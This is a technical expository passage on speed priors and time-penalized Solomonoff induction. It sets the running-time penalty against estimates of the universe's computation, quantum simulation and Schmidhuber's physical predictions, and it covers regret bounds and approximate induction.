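where ρ is the density of matter (about 10^(−27) kilograms per cubic metre), c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe (about 10^10 years). A related calculation puts the information that all this matter can hold at about 10^90 bits, or 10^120 if gravity can store information too.

The figure of 10^120 is an upper limit on what a computer made from all the matter in the universe could have done by now. It is also a lower limit on the operations a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. (A program that found short cuts might need fewer.)

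No feasible time cut-off would therefore allow a direct simulation. An inductor would need all the matter in the universe and all the time since the big bang to run a single hypothesis for 10^120 steps. Lloyd estimated, deliberately generously, that all man-made computers had performed 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote. Even computers a billion billion times faster would perform only 10^49 operations in the same time.

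A proportional penalty excludes the simulation just as firmly. At one bit per million steps, the penalty for 10^120 steps is 10^114 bits. In the last section's example, the heuristic's penalty under this rule grew by 0.003 bits for each new bit of data. At that rate, even if the simulation's penalty stopped growing, the heuristic would fall behind only after about 3 × 10^116 bits of data, far more than the roughly 10^90 bits that all the matter in the universe can hold.

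Under Levin's rule, the same 10^120 steps add 399 bits to the program's penalty. If the program is 1,000 bits long, its total penalty is 1,399 bits, far below the heuristic's 7,030 after a million bits of data. The program outweighs the lookup table after about 1,400 bits of data, roughly two lines of text. Schmidhuber's S also adds 399 bits for the running time, but it counts the program's length twice.

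These figures change little even if the estimate is badly wrong. An error of a factor of a billion changes the logarithmic penalty by 30 bits. For a universe close to the density at which gravity just balances its expansion, Lloyd's count grows with the square of the age, so doubling the age would add two bits to the penalty.

*Efficient Induction*, an online essay about priors over hypotheses that are quick to compute, favours a logarithmic penalty for this reason. The essay represents a universe by a starting state and a logical circuit that computes each moment from the one before. When the same laws hold everywhere, a short program can generate the circuit by repeating one small piece at every point. Doubling the size of the universe then adds one bit to the penalty, as does doubling the number of points in a grid that approximates continuous space. If a hypothesis had to list every part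 of the circuit instead, a large universe would be extremely improbable. According to the essay, discarding all inefficient hypotheses would amount to capping the size of the universe.

### Quantum physics on a classical machine

Lloyd's figure counts operations on a quantum computer, but S and S_Kt measure running time on a classical one. The standard way to simulate a quantum system exactly on a classical machine is to store a number for every combination of its particles' states. If each particle has two possible states, N particles need 2^N numbers. For 300 particles that is about 10^90, which is also Lloyd's estimate of the number of bits in all the matter in the universe. Another method adds up the system's possible histories one at a time, which saves memory but still takes exponential time.

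Even a logarithmic penalty adds about one bit per particle, since the logarithm of 2^N is N. A lookup table takes about one bit for each bit of data, so any theory whose penalty in bits exceeds the length of the data ranks below the table. A camera that records a million bits per second for 80 years collects about 2.5 × 10^15 bits. A grain of salt contains about 10^18 atoms, so the inductor would still rank the lookup table above an exact simulation of the grain.

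For the whole observable universe, the charges for running time alone are as follows.

| Rule | Quantum machine, 10^120 steps | Classical machine, about 2^(10^90) steps |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of time | 399 bits | about 10^90 bits |
| One bit per million steps | 10^114 bits | about 2^(10^90) bits |
| Cut-off at 10^15 steps | excluded | excluded |

The right-hand column depends on the unproven assumption that classical computers have no much faster method. Classical computers can carry out any efficient quantum computation in a modest amount of memory, so a proof would also show that some problem solvable in that much memory needs more than polynomial time, which is a long-standing open question. Fast classical methods do exist for some quantum systems, such as a chain of particles whose states depend on one another only weakly.

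Measuring running time on a quantum machine would remove most of the penalty. Lloyd explains that a quantum computer can simulate any system with local interactions using as many quantum bits as the system itself has, and a number of operations proportional to the time simulated. He left open how large the overhead would be for the standard model of particle physics, and physicists don't yet have a complete quantum theory of gravity to simulate. But a millionfold overhead would add only 20 bits. *Efficient Induction* replaces its logical circuits with quantum circuits for the same reason, and describes the change as much less arbitrary than it looks.

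The choice of machine therefore matters far more here than in Solomonoff's own mixture, where changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a constant. With a time penalty, the choice also affects running time, and the best general methods for running quantum programs on a classical machine are exponentially slow. But using a quantum machine to define the prior changes only the weights. An inductor on a classical computer still couldn't run the simulation, and neither could a quantum computer that was a small part of the universe.

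In the online discussion of BoMAI, Wei Dai asked Michael Cohen whether his universal machine should be a quantum one, since the real world is quantum, and what would happen if the world could do some computations efficiently that the machine could not. Cohen replied that it made no difference to his theorems. He vaguely remembered that classical machines simulate quantum mechanics with a quadratic slowdown, so 100 steps on a quantum computer might become 10,000 on a classical one. Whatever the slowdown, the number of steps is finite, so the true environment keeps some weight.

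No known method achieves a quadratic slowdown for quantum systems in general, and Dai had an exponential slowdown in mind. With a penalty of one bit per million steps, 10,000 steps add a hundredth of a bit, while 2^100 steps add about 10^24 bits. Dai objected that the agent might then never receive enough data to give the true environment the most weight. Cohen agreed that this was bad in practice, although it didn't affect the theorems, which describe what happens eventually. He suggested, in reasoning he himself called shady, that the agent would still use the best models within its computation limit, and that these would make it intelligent enough once the limit exceeded the computation of a human brain. Dai also worried that the favoured model might contain an agent with its own aims.

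### How much of the universe a hypothesis has to compute

The estimates so far are for computing the entire observable universe, but the data may come from a single instrument in one room. A hypothesis could require less computation, and some ways of reducing the computation would keep the hypothesis true.

Nothing travels faster than light, so an observation depends only on its past light cone, the events from which a signal could have arrived in time. A program can leave out everything else and still print exactly the same data, so it satisfies realizability, which requires only a program with the right output. But the light cone of an observation made today reaches back to the big bang. In a simple calculation that ignores the expansion of space, it contains about a quarter of the events that Lloyd counted, which lowers a logarithmic penalty by only two bits.

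A program could save more time by starting from the state of the world an hour ago, but it would then have to contain a description of that state, covering far more than the room. In the Game of Life, a cell's colour depends on 9 cells one step earlier, 25 cells two steps earlier and about four million cells a thousand steps earlier. This is because, as Lewandowski and colleagues explain, a region and its immediate border determine the region's next state but not the border's, so predicting further ahead usually takes a wider border. For a room on earth, an exact prediction one hour ahead depends on everything within a light-hour, a sphere that reaches past Jupiter.

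The air in the room alone contains about 10^27 molecules, and a program with even one bit per molecule would rank below a lookup table of everything the camera recorded in 80 years. A program that starts from the big bang doesn't need those bits if the universe began in a simple state, but it has to compute all the history since then. Starting later replaces a very long running time with a very long program, and every rule in the last section penalizes program length.

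A program can simulate only the room by treating whatever comes through the walls and windows as random. It may contain the correct laws of physics and predict well until somebody knocks at the door. A program that also computed the street outside could have predicted the visitor's arrival, so the two programs assign different probabilities to the knock. The room program is not the true hypothesis, and the error bound that the true program would have guaranteed doesn't apply.

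A coarse model leaves out even more, because it describes temperatures, furniture and people instead of particles. Demski and Garrabrant expect any agent smaller than its world to need such models, and they note that models at different levels of detail may seriously contradict one another. A coarse model can predict adequately, but it satisfies realizability only if the missing details never change the probabilities of the observations. Some details do change those probabilities in a world where a single radioactive decay can trigger a Geiger counter.

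Demski and Garrabrant describe another way an agent smaller than the world might still have the right model of it. The agent could know the universe's exact laws and starting state but only approximate their consequences, so it would be unsure what would happen next. Solomonoff induction can't use this knowledge directly, because a hypothesis has to assign a probability to each observation before the inductor can adjust its weight. But a fast program inside the inductor could use it by reasoning about the laws instead of running them.

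## Whether an expensive universe is a less probable one

If two universes have equally simple laws, a time penalty gives less weight to the one that takes longer to compute. Anyone who treats these weights as the real probabilities should expect our universe to be quick to compute. Schmidhuber does, and he drew predictions about physics from this. Yudkowsky argues that how much computation a hypothesis requires has no bearing on whether it is true.

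### Schmidhuber's argument from scarce computation

The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse suggested in the 1960s that the universe is being computed on something like a grid of simple processors. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, adopts this idea and assumes that a deterministic program produces the world's entire history. Solomonoff required only that the probabilities be computable, which allows for randomness.

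In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber wants to exclude chance because a random string has no short explanation. A universe drawn at random would therefore remain partly unexplained. He instead supposes that a single program, which can be very short, runs every possible program, and that our world is one of its outputs.

Schmidhuber imagines a "Great Programmer" who may have far more computing power than our universe could hold but is still bound by the limits of computation. Running every program takes time, so a sensible Great Programmer would use FAST, which runs all programs in phases. An observer in a world produced by one of these programs can infer that the computer was powerful enough to produce at least one such observer, but can't tell which phase FAST has reached or whether the world is a by-product of a search for something else.

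Schmidhuber thinks it reasonable for the observer to assume that a Great Programmer is less willing to run a search the more computation it needs, and that the probability of anything needing more than n steps is inversely proportional to n. The rest of his argument depends on this assumption, which leads to his speed prior S. Under S, the observer should expect to live in a world that a short and fast program can compute.

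In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, he compares the assumption to the files on an ordinary computer. Most of them took microseconds to compute, some took seconds, a few took hours and very few took days. But that pattern depends on the patience and budgets of computer users, and we know of no such limits on whatever might compute a universe. A Great Programmer who never stopped running FAST would complete every phase. The rate at which probability falls with computing time is also a choice. If each phase of FAST had a quarter of the probability of the previous one instead of half, the probability of needing more than n steps would fall as 1/n².

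### His predictions and the evidence so far

Under S, the history of the universe has at most an even chance of continuing into the next phase of FAST. Schmidhuber concludes that the probability of the universe lasting 2^n times longer than it already has is at most 2^(−n). Astronomers expect the smallest stars to burn for trillions of years, but someone who believed in S would give the universe, now about 14 billion years old, at most about a one in a thousand chance of reaching 14 trillion years. They would give an infinite future a probability of zero. Schmidhuber allows an exception if the early universe was much harder to compute than the later one.

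He acknowledges that this conflicts with mainstream physics and that nobody can verify it. Waiting another century wouldn't help much, because that adds less than one part in a hundred million to the age of the universe, and even a believer in S expects the universe to last that long.

Schmidhuber's second prediction is that apparently random events are not random. The time when a neutron decays, for example, would come from a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output only looks random. The digits of pi also look random, although a short program computes them. He expects measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated even when the particles are far apart, to be pseudorandom too.

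This prediction is connected to S counting a program's length twice. If 1,000 bits are truly random, S gives all 2^1000 possible results a combined probability of only about 2^(−1000). Someone who holds S as a prior is therefore practically certain that a generator produced the bits. The variant S_Kt counts length once and gives the random results a combined probability of about one divided by the running time, so someone who holds it could still consider chance a serious possibility.

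Physicists know of no pattern in neutron decay that would reveal a generator. Schmidhuber suspected that this was because few people had looked. Experiments since 2015 have ruled out, under weak assumptions, any theory in which each entangled particle carries its own instructions and no influence travels faster than light. They don't rule out Schmidhuber's version, because he allows the generator to link distant events.

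Schmidhuber thought that the generator might not be very hard to find, and suggested searching for it by running all candidate programs. But he had no limit on how long the search would take, and he accepted that failing to find the generator by any given date would not refute the prediction, though finding it would confirm it. Also, no efficient test can distinguish the output of a cryptographically secure generator from random output. So even if S is right and there is a generator, physicists may never detect it.

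The prediction about quantum computers is easier to test. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* makes predictions about particle decay, quantum measurements and the duration of the universe, but not about quantum computers. Schmidhuber added that prediction in *The New AI*, writing that large-scale quantum computation "will not work well" because it would need exponentially growing resources. The lecture narrows the claim to universal quantum computers that could break cryptographic codes, and says that machines that simulate quantum systems may work nicely.

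The penalty would begin to matter for a quantum computer with about 400 error-free quantum bits, supposing that a classical computer can run the rest of our universe in 10^120 steps using some fast approximation to quantum physics. Simulating N quantum bits by the standard method takes about 2^N steps. For 50 quantum bits this is about 10^15 steps, a negligible addition, but for 400 it is about as many as the rest of the universe takes. A working machine with 1,000 would add about 600 bits to the universe's penalty, so a believer in S should be almost certain that such a machine will fail.

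Existing machines are not yet at that point. A reader commenting on *A computational complexity argument for many worlds* (2024), an online essay by the blogger jessicata, reported that machines with up to 50 interacting quantum bits had computed functions that a classical supercomputer could check but not compute. The reader added that research prototypes with more than 1,000 quantum bits existed, but that error correction used up many of them. In December 2024, researchers at Google reported that errors in a stored quantum bit became rarer as they used more physical quantum bits to protect it, as the theory of error correction predicts. No quantum computer is publicly known to have broken encryption of the strength in everyday use. The prediction has therefore not been refuted, but engineers have found no sign of the barrier it implies.

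Such a barrier would have consequences beyond computing. In *Happy New Year! My response to M. I. Dyakonov*, a reply to a physicist sceptical about quantum computers, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asks what else would have to be true if large quantum computers were impossible. For example, he asks whether a classical computer could then efficiently simulate every quantum system that can plausibly arise in nature. Schmidhuber's position requires the answer to be roughly yes, because ordinary matter is made of quantum systems too.

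He also predicted that algorithms relying on truly random inputs from the environment would not scale well. Programmers routinely use pseudorandom numbers in such algorithms with good results, so it is hard to say what a failure to scale would look like.

### Counting laws instead of steps

Physicists accept quantum mechanics without penalizing it for being slow to simulate. *Decoherence is Simple* (Yudkowsky, 2008) argues that they are right, as part of a defense of the many-worlds interpretation. On this interpretation, measurements obey the same quantum rules as everything else. When a measurement has two possible outcomes, both occur, and the observer ends up in two branches of the world that no longer affect each other. Critics object that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, counts against a theory with so many worlds.

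Yudkowsky replies that probability has to be divided among alternatives that exclude one another. The tenth bit of a program is either 0 or 1, so probability given to programs with a 0 there is not available to programs with a 1. Each further bit therefore halves a program's share. Steps and memory are not choices between alternatives, so using more of them does not reduce that share.

On this view, an object counts against a theory only if the theory has to mention it individually. Yudkowsky gives the example of a surprising billiards shot. An explanation that needs ten particular collisions is less probable than one that needs five, because each collision is a detail that might be false. A gram of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10^23 atoms, but chemists accepted this on a finite amount of evidence because the same few laws describe every atom. A theory with a separate law for each atom would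 be much less probable. Many-worlds doesn't have to list its branches, because the equations of quantum mechanics generate them. Yudkowsky grants that many-worlds would take even more computation to simulate than other versions of quantum mechanics, but points out that simulating the wave function, the mathematical description of a quantum system, takes an exponential amount of computation in all of them.

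The point about dividing probability shows that a prior doesn't need a time penalty, but a prior can have one and still divide probability consistently, as S does. If Schmidhuber were right about the Great Programmer, running time would be evidence about which worlds exist.

Yudkowsky's other reason is that the universe has repeatedly turned out to be larger than people thought, and a rule that assigned every larger universe a lower probability would have done badly each time. For example, people once invoked Occam's razor against the idea that nebulae, the faint patches of light in the night sky, were distant galaxies, because it implied so many more stars.

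How much a longer running time lowers a universe's probability depends on the penalty rule. Replacing one galaxy with a hundred billion similar ones multiplies the running time by about 10^11. Under a logarithmic penalty, this adds 37 bits, about as much information as five letters of text. The smaller universe might not be more probable even then, because its program has to specify that matter stops at the edge of one galaxy, which also takes bits. Under a penalty of one bit per million steps, the larger universe's penalty is about a hundred billion times the smaller one's, and the bits saved by not specifying an edge could not make up the difference.

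Yudkowsky also describes a spaceship that travels so far away that the expansion of space prevents any further signal from reaching us. He thinks we should believe that the ship still exists, because its disappearance would need an additional law. Under a logarithmic penalty, the same conclusion usually follows. Deleting everything beyond our reach reduces the penalty by only ten bits if it makes the computation a thousand times shorter, and describing the extra law could easily take more bits than that. Under a proportional penalty, the hypothesis that deletes the ship becomes more probable as soon as the shorter computation reduces the penalty by more bits than the law adds.

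Schmidhuber and Yudkowsky disagree less than it first appears. In *The New AI*, Schmidhuber calls many-worlds a comparatively simple theory and says that the unobservable worlds make it simpler and more acceptable. But he also thinks that we are more likely to find ourselves in a branch that a short, fast program computes, whereas Yudkowsky does not think the program's speed affects that likelihood.

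### Many worlds under a time penalty

Even people who accept a time penalty as a belief disagree about what it implies for many-worlds. jessicata favours universes that contain many observers for each step of computation, reasoning that a large reality runs computations that need few steps more often, so more observers find themselves in those computations.

Suppose that the wave function has 2^100 branches, each with 10^15 observers, and that a classical computer has to simulate all of them. If only one branch contained real observers, all this computation would produce 10^15 of them. If every branch contains real observers, their number grows with the computation, so each observer requires about as much computation as in an ordinary world. jessicata concludes that many-worlds is more likely, assuming that quantum computers can be built and that classical computers can't simulate them efficiently.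 A quantum machine could compute a universe with observers in only one branch without needing so much computation per observer, but jessicata regards a quantum machine as a more complicated starting point. She is not confident in the conclusion and expects her way of counting observers to be its most contentious assumption.

*Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?*, another online essay, reaches the opposite conclusion. (BQP=BPP is the claim that classical computers can efficiently do whatever quantum computers can.) The essay gives later steps of a computation less weight than earlier ones, probably in proportion to 1/t² at step t. If a program simulates a person tossing a coin and then continues with both outcomes, it has 2^N copies to run after N tosses, and it takes about 2^N steps to get there. Each copy then has a weight of about 2^(−2N), so together they have about 2^(−N).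 The person should therefore expect to exist early on, before much branching has happened. The essay concludes that our existence is evidence against many-worlds, and that our observation of quantum effects is evidence that classical computers can simulate them efficiently.

The two essays weight late steps differently. Discounting by 1/t² makes the total weight of the copies shrink with every toss, whereas counting observers per step lets the growing number of copies offset the growing amount of work. Nobody has proposed an experiment that would show which weighting is right. So someone who accepts Schmidhuber's premise that computation is scarce cannot tell from that premise alone what kind of quantum world to expect.

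### Charging for the size of a circuit

*Efficient Induction* tries to favor efficient universes without making large ones improbable. It starts from the extended Church-Turing thesis, which it states as the claim that the universe is computable in polynomial time. If ordinary computability is a good reason to ignore uncomputable worlds, efficient computability might be a reason to narrow the hypotheses further.

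The essay's hypotheses are short programs that print a starting state and a logical circuit that computes each state from the previous one. A prior based only on program length would not account for efficiency, so the essay considers adding a penalty based on the logarithm of the running time or circuit size. Known physical theories score well under such a penalty, because their laws are short and uniform and their enormous size adds only a few hundred bits.

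A stricter rule would limit the circuit's size relative to the size of the universe. The essay says this is doomed to fail but doesn't explain why. One possible reason, suggested in the comments, is that a hypothesis can pad the universe with junk. Suppose the rule allows ten circuit parts for every bit of the state. A world of 1,000 bits that needs a million parts breaks the rule. If its program adds 99,000 unused bits, the world has 100,000 bits and satisfies the rule, although it does nothing new. The instruction to add them is short, so the limit excludes hardly anything.

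A different problem with an absolute limit on computation is that it would cap the size of the universe, and our own limited computing power gives us no reason to believe in such a cap. The essay considers this limit because we can't use inefficient hypotheses to make predictions, so we might as well discard them. It acknowledges that it has no comparable justification for its logarithmic penalty either, except that the penalty has worked well for physical theories so far.

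### Which penalties the universe refutes

In the comments on *Efficient Induction*, its author said that the speed prior seemed much worse than the circuit proposal. A reader agreed and called the speed prior "flat-out falsified by the observed extreme computational cost of physics." The comment gives no calculation, and whether the claim is right depends on which penalty one has in mind.

As a belief about the world, a cut-off at 10^15 steps is false if our universe needs 10^120. No evidence could correct it, because a hypothesis that starts with zero weight stays at zero. A penalty of one bit per million steps leaves the true universe with a weight above zero, but overcoming the penalty would take more data than all the matter in the universe can store. People who held either belief would never accept the universe's true size, whatever they observed, so the falsification objection succeeds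 against both.

A logarithmic penalty works much better if we measure running time on a quantum computer. The penalty is then only about 400 bits, so a reasoner who starts out expecting a universe that takes little computation will soon accept one that takes a lot.

Schmidhuber's postulate gives all the worlds that need more than 10^120 steps a combined probability of about 10^(−120), so before seeing any data, someone who believed it should have been almost certain that our world needs fewer. A prior with no time penalty doesn't imply such confidence. If our world does need more than 10^120 steps, the postulate is a poor description of how worlds come about, even though someone using it to predict would lose little.

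Schmidhuber's defenders have two possible replies. One is that the worlds that take the least computation contain no observers, so we should compare our universe only with worlds that do. A single star with planets might be enough for observers to exist. The observable universe has at least 10^22 stars, and the base-2 logarithm of that number is about 73. So the large universe is at a disadvantage only if limiting the program to one star takes fewer than 73 bits of extra instructions. Producing a convincing sky for astronomers as well would take many more.

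The other reply is that we only infer how much computation physics takes, from the theory that explains our data. If a program needing less computation could produce the same data, S would favour it, and the 10^120 steps would be a fact only about our theory. A comment on *Is quantum phenomena anthropic evidence for BQP=BPP?* warns that the program needing the least computation might compute your brain in detail and only approximate everything else. Anyone who believes in S and gives this reply should expect the approximations to fail when someone builds a device that depends on details that take a lot of computation to simulate exactly, such as a large quantum computer.

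That makes quantum computing the crucial test for Schmidhuber's version of S, which is defined on a classical machine. If no classical program can reproduce our observations quickly, even the logarithm of the running time is about 10^90 bits, so S gives a plain list of the observations a higher probability than the laws of physics, and the objection is correct. If classical shortcuts exist for everything that happens in nature, the objection fails, and large quantum computers should not work.

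*Efficient Induction* avoids the problem by switching to quantum circuits. jessicata finds it awkward to build quantum computation into a prior, because a prior is not supposed to depend on observations. The switch would also be less convincing if physics kept requiring further switches. Aaronson writes in *More “tweets”* that we have no convincing counterexample to the extended Church-Turing thesis other than quantum mechanics. If he is right, this one switch may be enough.

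### A penalty held as a belief or adopted to save computing

Some of the argument over speed priors comes from confusing two claims. In an online exchange, *It’s the program length that matters not it’s time or memory performance*, someone said that the speed prior leads to worse predictions. One reader asked whether this meant that the speed prior was not the "true prior", the one that matches what the universe is doing. Another thought the remark might be about which prior works best for someone with little computation.

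A penalty can express a belief about the computing resources of whatever produces the world, or it can be adopted to save the inductor's own computation. The two sets of resources are independent, so the universe could run on an unlimited machine while we predict it with a laptop.

Schmidhuber appeals to limits on both the predictor and the machine generating the data. *The New AI* introduces the speed prior by objecting that Solomonoff's mixture is practically infeasible, which is a problem for the predictor. It then justifies the postulate by supposing that the generating machine is short of resources. The predictor's problem does not support that supposition. S_Kt also takes a lot of computation, as Filan and colleagues showed, so it does not solve the predictor's problem. A cut-off does reduce the computation, because it limits how long each program runs.

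Someone who penalizes hypotheses for their computation time only to save computation is making no claim about the universe, so the universe's size can't refute the penalty. Similarly, an engineer can design a bridge with Newton's laws while being certain that relativity is more accurate. The penalty is open to criticism if another method predicts better with the same amount of computation.

However, an engineer can keep the belief in relativity separate from the calculations for the bridge. An inductor bases every prediction on a single set of weights, so if it drops a hypothesis to save time, it then predicts as though that hypothesis were certainly false. A physicist who cannot simulate a quantum computer with 1,000 error-free quantum bits can still say that, according to quantum mechanics, it would work. The inductor can give that answer for the same reason only if one of the fast programs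 it has kept can draw conclusions from quantum mechanics without simulating the machine.

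## The view that the best affordable predictor is enough

If the true universe takes too much computation to simulate, nobody else with the same computer could simulate it to make predictions either. Some people conclude that a time-limited inductor loses little by leaving the true universe out of its hypotheses. It will still predict nearly as well as the best program that runs within its time limit, and a short proof supports this without assuming anything about where the data come from.

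### The regret bound

Suppose we score each prediction by its log loss, which is −log2 of the probability it assigned to the bit that occurred. A certain and correct prediction has zero loss, and a guess of one half has a loss of one bit. The total loss on a string x is −log2 of the probability assigned to x. An inductor's regret is its total loss minus that of the best hypothesis in its class.

Let ξ be a mixture that gives hypothesis ν the weight w. For every string x:

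ξ(x) ≥ w · ν(x)

−log2 ξ(x) ≤ −log2 ν(x) + log2(1/w)

total loss of the mixture ≤ total loss of ν + log2(1/w)

The first line holds because the mixture is a sum of nonnegative terms, one of which is w · ν(x). Taking logarithms gives the second line, and the third restates it. The proof does not depend on the source of the data, so the bound holds even if no true program exists.

In the earlier example of a million bits from an instrument, a limit of 10^15 steps excluded the world simulation and left the heuristic as the best remaining predictor. Its program takes 5,000 bits and its errors add 2,000, so the mixture loses at most 7,000 bits in total, whereas assigning 50% to every bit would lose a million. A predictor that assigned 99.5% probability to each bit that occurred would also lose about 7,000 bits.

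| Data | Heuristic's own loss | Most the limited mixture can lose | Most it could lose with the simulation included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million bits | 2,000 | 7,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 billion bits | 2,000,000 | 2,005,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 trillion bits | 2,000,000,000 | 2,000,005,000 | 1,000 |

The 5,000 bits are lost only once, in finding the heuristic, and soon stop mattering, but the heuristic's errors continue for as long as the data do. Excluding the true universe therefore adds about 0.002 bits of loss per prediction here, and it would add far more if the best program within the time limit predicted poorly.

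The bound also makes Putnam's sequence less worrying. An inductor facing that sequence loses at least one bit per step. By the bound, every program of weight w in its class loses at least n − log2(1/w) bits over n steps, so no program within the inductor's time limit would have done noticeably better than tossing a coin.

A small log loss also keeps the inductor's probabilities close to the true ones. Suppose the source involves chance and the heuristic loses on average 0.002 bits per step more than a predictor who knows the true probabilities. In the long run the inductor's excess loss is no larger, and a standard inequality then implies that the typical (root-mean-square) gap between its probabilities and the true ones is below 3 percentage points. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, also note that predictions remain good if the class contains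 something close enough to the true process. In general, though, they regard having the true process in the class as essential.

### Treating the best approximation as the truth

In his exchange with Wei Dai about BoMAI, Michael Cohen based a similar argument on what he called a "k-optimal subjective probability". This is the distribution closest to the true probabilities among those a universal machine can sample from in k steps. He measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the expected extra log loss from using such a distribution instead of the true probabilities.

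Suppose the true chance of rain tomorrow is 71%, but the best estimate any program can compute in k steps is 64%. An agent limited to k steps can't find out what accounts for the difference, so Cohen suggested that, for that agent, 64% is effectively the objective probability. He then imagined excluding every world-model that needs more than k steps and replacing the true model in his proofs with the k-optimal model. The agent would reach its maximum intelligence much sooner, but that maximum would be lower.

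Cohen offered this only as an intuition. The regret bound still holds after the substitution because its proof doesn't depend on the process that actually generated the data. His own theorems may not, since they assume the data really came from the model in question.

### Why there might be good approximations

The argument is reassuring only if some program that runs within the time limit predicts well. *More and Less than Solomonoff Induction*, an essay by the blogger Manfred, gives a reason to expect one. Its simplest example is a program that predicts whichever bit has been more common so far. This program does better than chance if simple sequences are more likely than complicated ones, because repetition is then more likely than a break in the pattern. It would have no advantage if all sequences were equally likely.

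The essay's more general case is coarse-graining, in which a simple program tracks only some properties of a complicated one. Take a row of black and white cells in which a cell becomes black if an odd number of cells among itself and its two neighbours are black. Group the cells in pairs, and call a pair "same" if its colours match and "different" if they don't. After two steps, a pair is "different" exactly when an odd number of pairs among itself and its two neighbours were "different". So "same, different, same", with only "same" pairs around it, always becomes "different, different, different" after two steps, which is the pattern in Manfred's illustration.

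A program that tracks only the pairs has half as many values to update, half as often. It doesn't distinguish a black pair from a white one, but it predicts what it does track without error. The pairs also obey the same rule as the cells, so we can group them again. After ten rounds of grouping, the program does about a millionth of the work and still predicts whether each block of 1,024 cells contains an odd number of black ones.

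Most coarse-grainings are inexact, meaning that most states of the detailed system follow the coarse rule but some do not. Manfred argues that this is still enough to predict better than chance, but gives no general estimate of how much better. He raises a difficult case in a later essay, *Limited agents need approximate induction* (2015), where he points out that a tiny difference in starting conditions can change a hurricane's course. The amount of detail a model leaves out is therefore a poor guide to how wrong it will be.

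The 2015 essay also shows how an approximate model can count in a mixture that accepts only exact matches. The model needs a list of its mistakes. Divide the data into chunks of L bits, and begin each chunk with the positions of the bits that the model gets wrong. If the model is wrong about a fraction P of N bits, the list takes at most about

(N/L) · log2(P·L) + N · P · log2(L) bits

For the heuristic, which made 140 mistakes in a million bits, this comes to about 2,030 bits with chunks of 16,384 bits. Another mistake would add 14 bits for its position, so the hypothesis that the heuristic is right about the next bit has roughly 16,000 times the weight of the hypothesis that it is wrong. The heuristic's record justifies odds of only about 7,000 to 1. Manfred left open whether a better chunk length would make the odds match the heuristic's accuracy.

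Manfred adds that an inductor can predict a processed version of the data, such as a smoothed price instead of every fluctuation. He also compares his approach with probably approximately correct learning, a theory of machine learning. In that theory, the hypothesis that best fits the examples is probably close to the best in the set, even if none is true, provided there are enough randomly sampled examples and the set is small enough to search completely. He concedes that observations made over time are not a random sample. The regret bound doesn't require random sampling, but the inductor has to run every hypothesis in its class.

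### The parallel with an uncomputable universe

Defenders of Solomonoff induction already have an answer for the more extreme case of an uncomputable universe. The full mixture doesn't contain that universe either, but it contains every computable way of making predictions, including whatever systematic methods people use. By the regret bound, none of these methods can beat the mixture by more than a constant.

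*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a coin whose chance of heads is an uncomputable number. No program can compute that chance exactly, but a program can use a fraction as close to it as we like. If the chance is near 0.3, a fraction within 0.0005 of it loses less than one bit per million tosses. As the data grow, the mixture's weight shifts to programs with closer fractions, and its predictions approach the true chance.

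In an example from an online discussion, an orb in space emits the digits of Chaitin's constant, the probability that a randomly chosen program eventually stops. No program can compute these digits, and neither can a person who correctly guesses what the orb is doing, so that person can't out-predict the inductor. Once the digits have appeared, programs in the mixture can use them to predict other things, such as which theorems mathematicians will prove. A time-limited inductor can likewise use the results of computations that exceed its time limit if somebody else runs them. It may be unable to simulate the atmosphere, but if a supercomputer's forecast appears in its data, a very fast program can copy it.

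The parallel is weaker than it looks, because nobody can compute an uncomputable sequence, but somebody with a larger computer may be able to run a program that the inductor's limits excluded. The regret bound compares the inductor only with programs within those limits. Leike's coin is predictable because computable chances come arbitrarily close to the true one. Under a fixed time limit, the best available approximation to a process that takes too long to compute may be some distance from it, and more data will not bring it closer.

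### Interventions, rare cases and unscored questions

The regret bound concerns predictions of the data that actually arrive. For instance, a program that predicts a harbour's tides with a fitted sum of waves has no term for a breakwater. If the town builds one, the program's predictions will go wrong and the mixture will shift its weight to other programs. The bound covers the readings before and after the change, so the mixture's total excess error is limited. But the town wants to know the breakwater's effect before deciding whether to build it, and no reading in the record tests that forecast.

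One reply is to give the inductor more varied data. If it has observed hundreds of harbours, some of them with breakwaters, then programs that can predict the effect of a breakwater will already have gained weight. The inductor could also take the town's proposed actions as inputs. Neither remedy helps with an action unlike any in the data, because no observation has yet tested the programs' differing predictions about it.

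Rare cases are hard for a similar reason. Suppose that two programs agree about everything except an alarm that goes off once in a million bits. One program gives the actual event a probability of only 1 in 1,000, so it loses about 10 bits each time. The other predicts the event almost perfectly but is 1,000 bits longer. The better program needs about 100 alarms, or 100 million bits of data, to make up for its lower prior weight. Until then, the inductor's average loss from alarms is only about 0.00001 bits per prediction, however much harm each missed alarm does.

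The full mixture has this weakness too. Hutter (2005), in *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, notes that Solomonoff's theorem limits the number of large errors but not when they occur. If the universe is computable, the full mixture eventually stops making large errors, but a time-limited inductor may keep making them for as long as the best program within its time limit does.

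Predictions about some questions are never scored. Before anyone builds a large quantum computer, a program on which it works and a program on which it fails may have predicted every observation equally well. Only their prior weights distinguish them, and a time limit may have excluded the program based on the correct physics. Manfred admits a related gap in his proposal for approximate induction. An agent that has learnt the laws of physics should still believe, in some sense, that they hold in a complicated situation for which it uses a rough model, but his proposal doesn't capture this belief.

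Someone who cares only about predictions can reply that a question with no observable consequences doesn't affect any decision. That reply works for questions that will never have such consequences, but not for the quantum computer, because engineers have to decide whether to fund it before they can make the observations.

### Following only the best program

Running every program that fits within the time limit takes a lot of computation, so a practical inductor might keep only the one with the smallest penalty. Statisticians call this the minimum description length method when the penalty is the length of the hypothesis plus the bits needed to correct its predictions. Poland and Hutter observe that much of machine learning approximates this method. For example, training a neural network with a penalty on complexity amounts to searching for one good model and then predicting with it alone.

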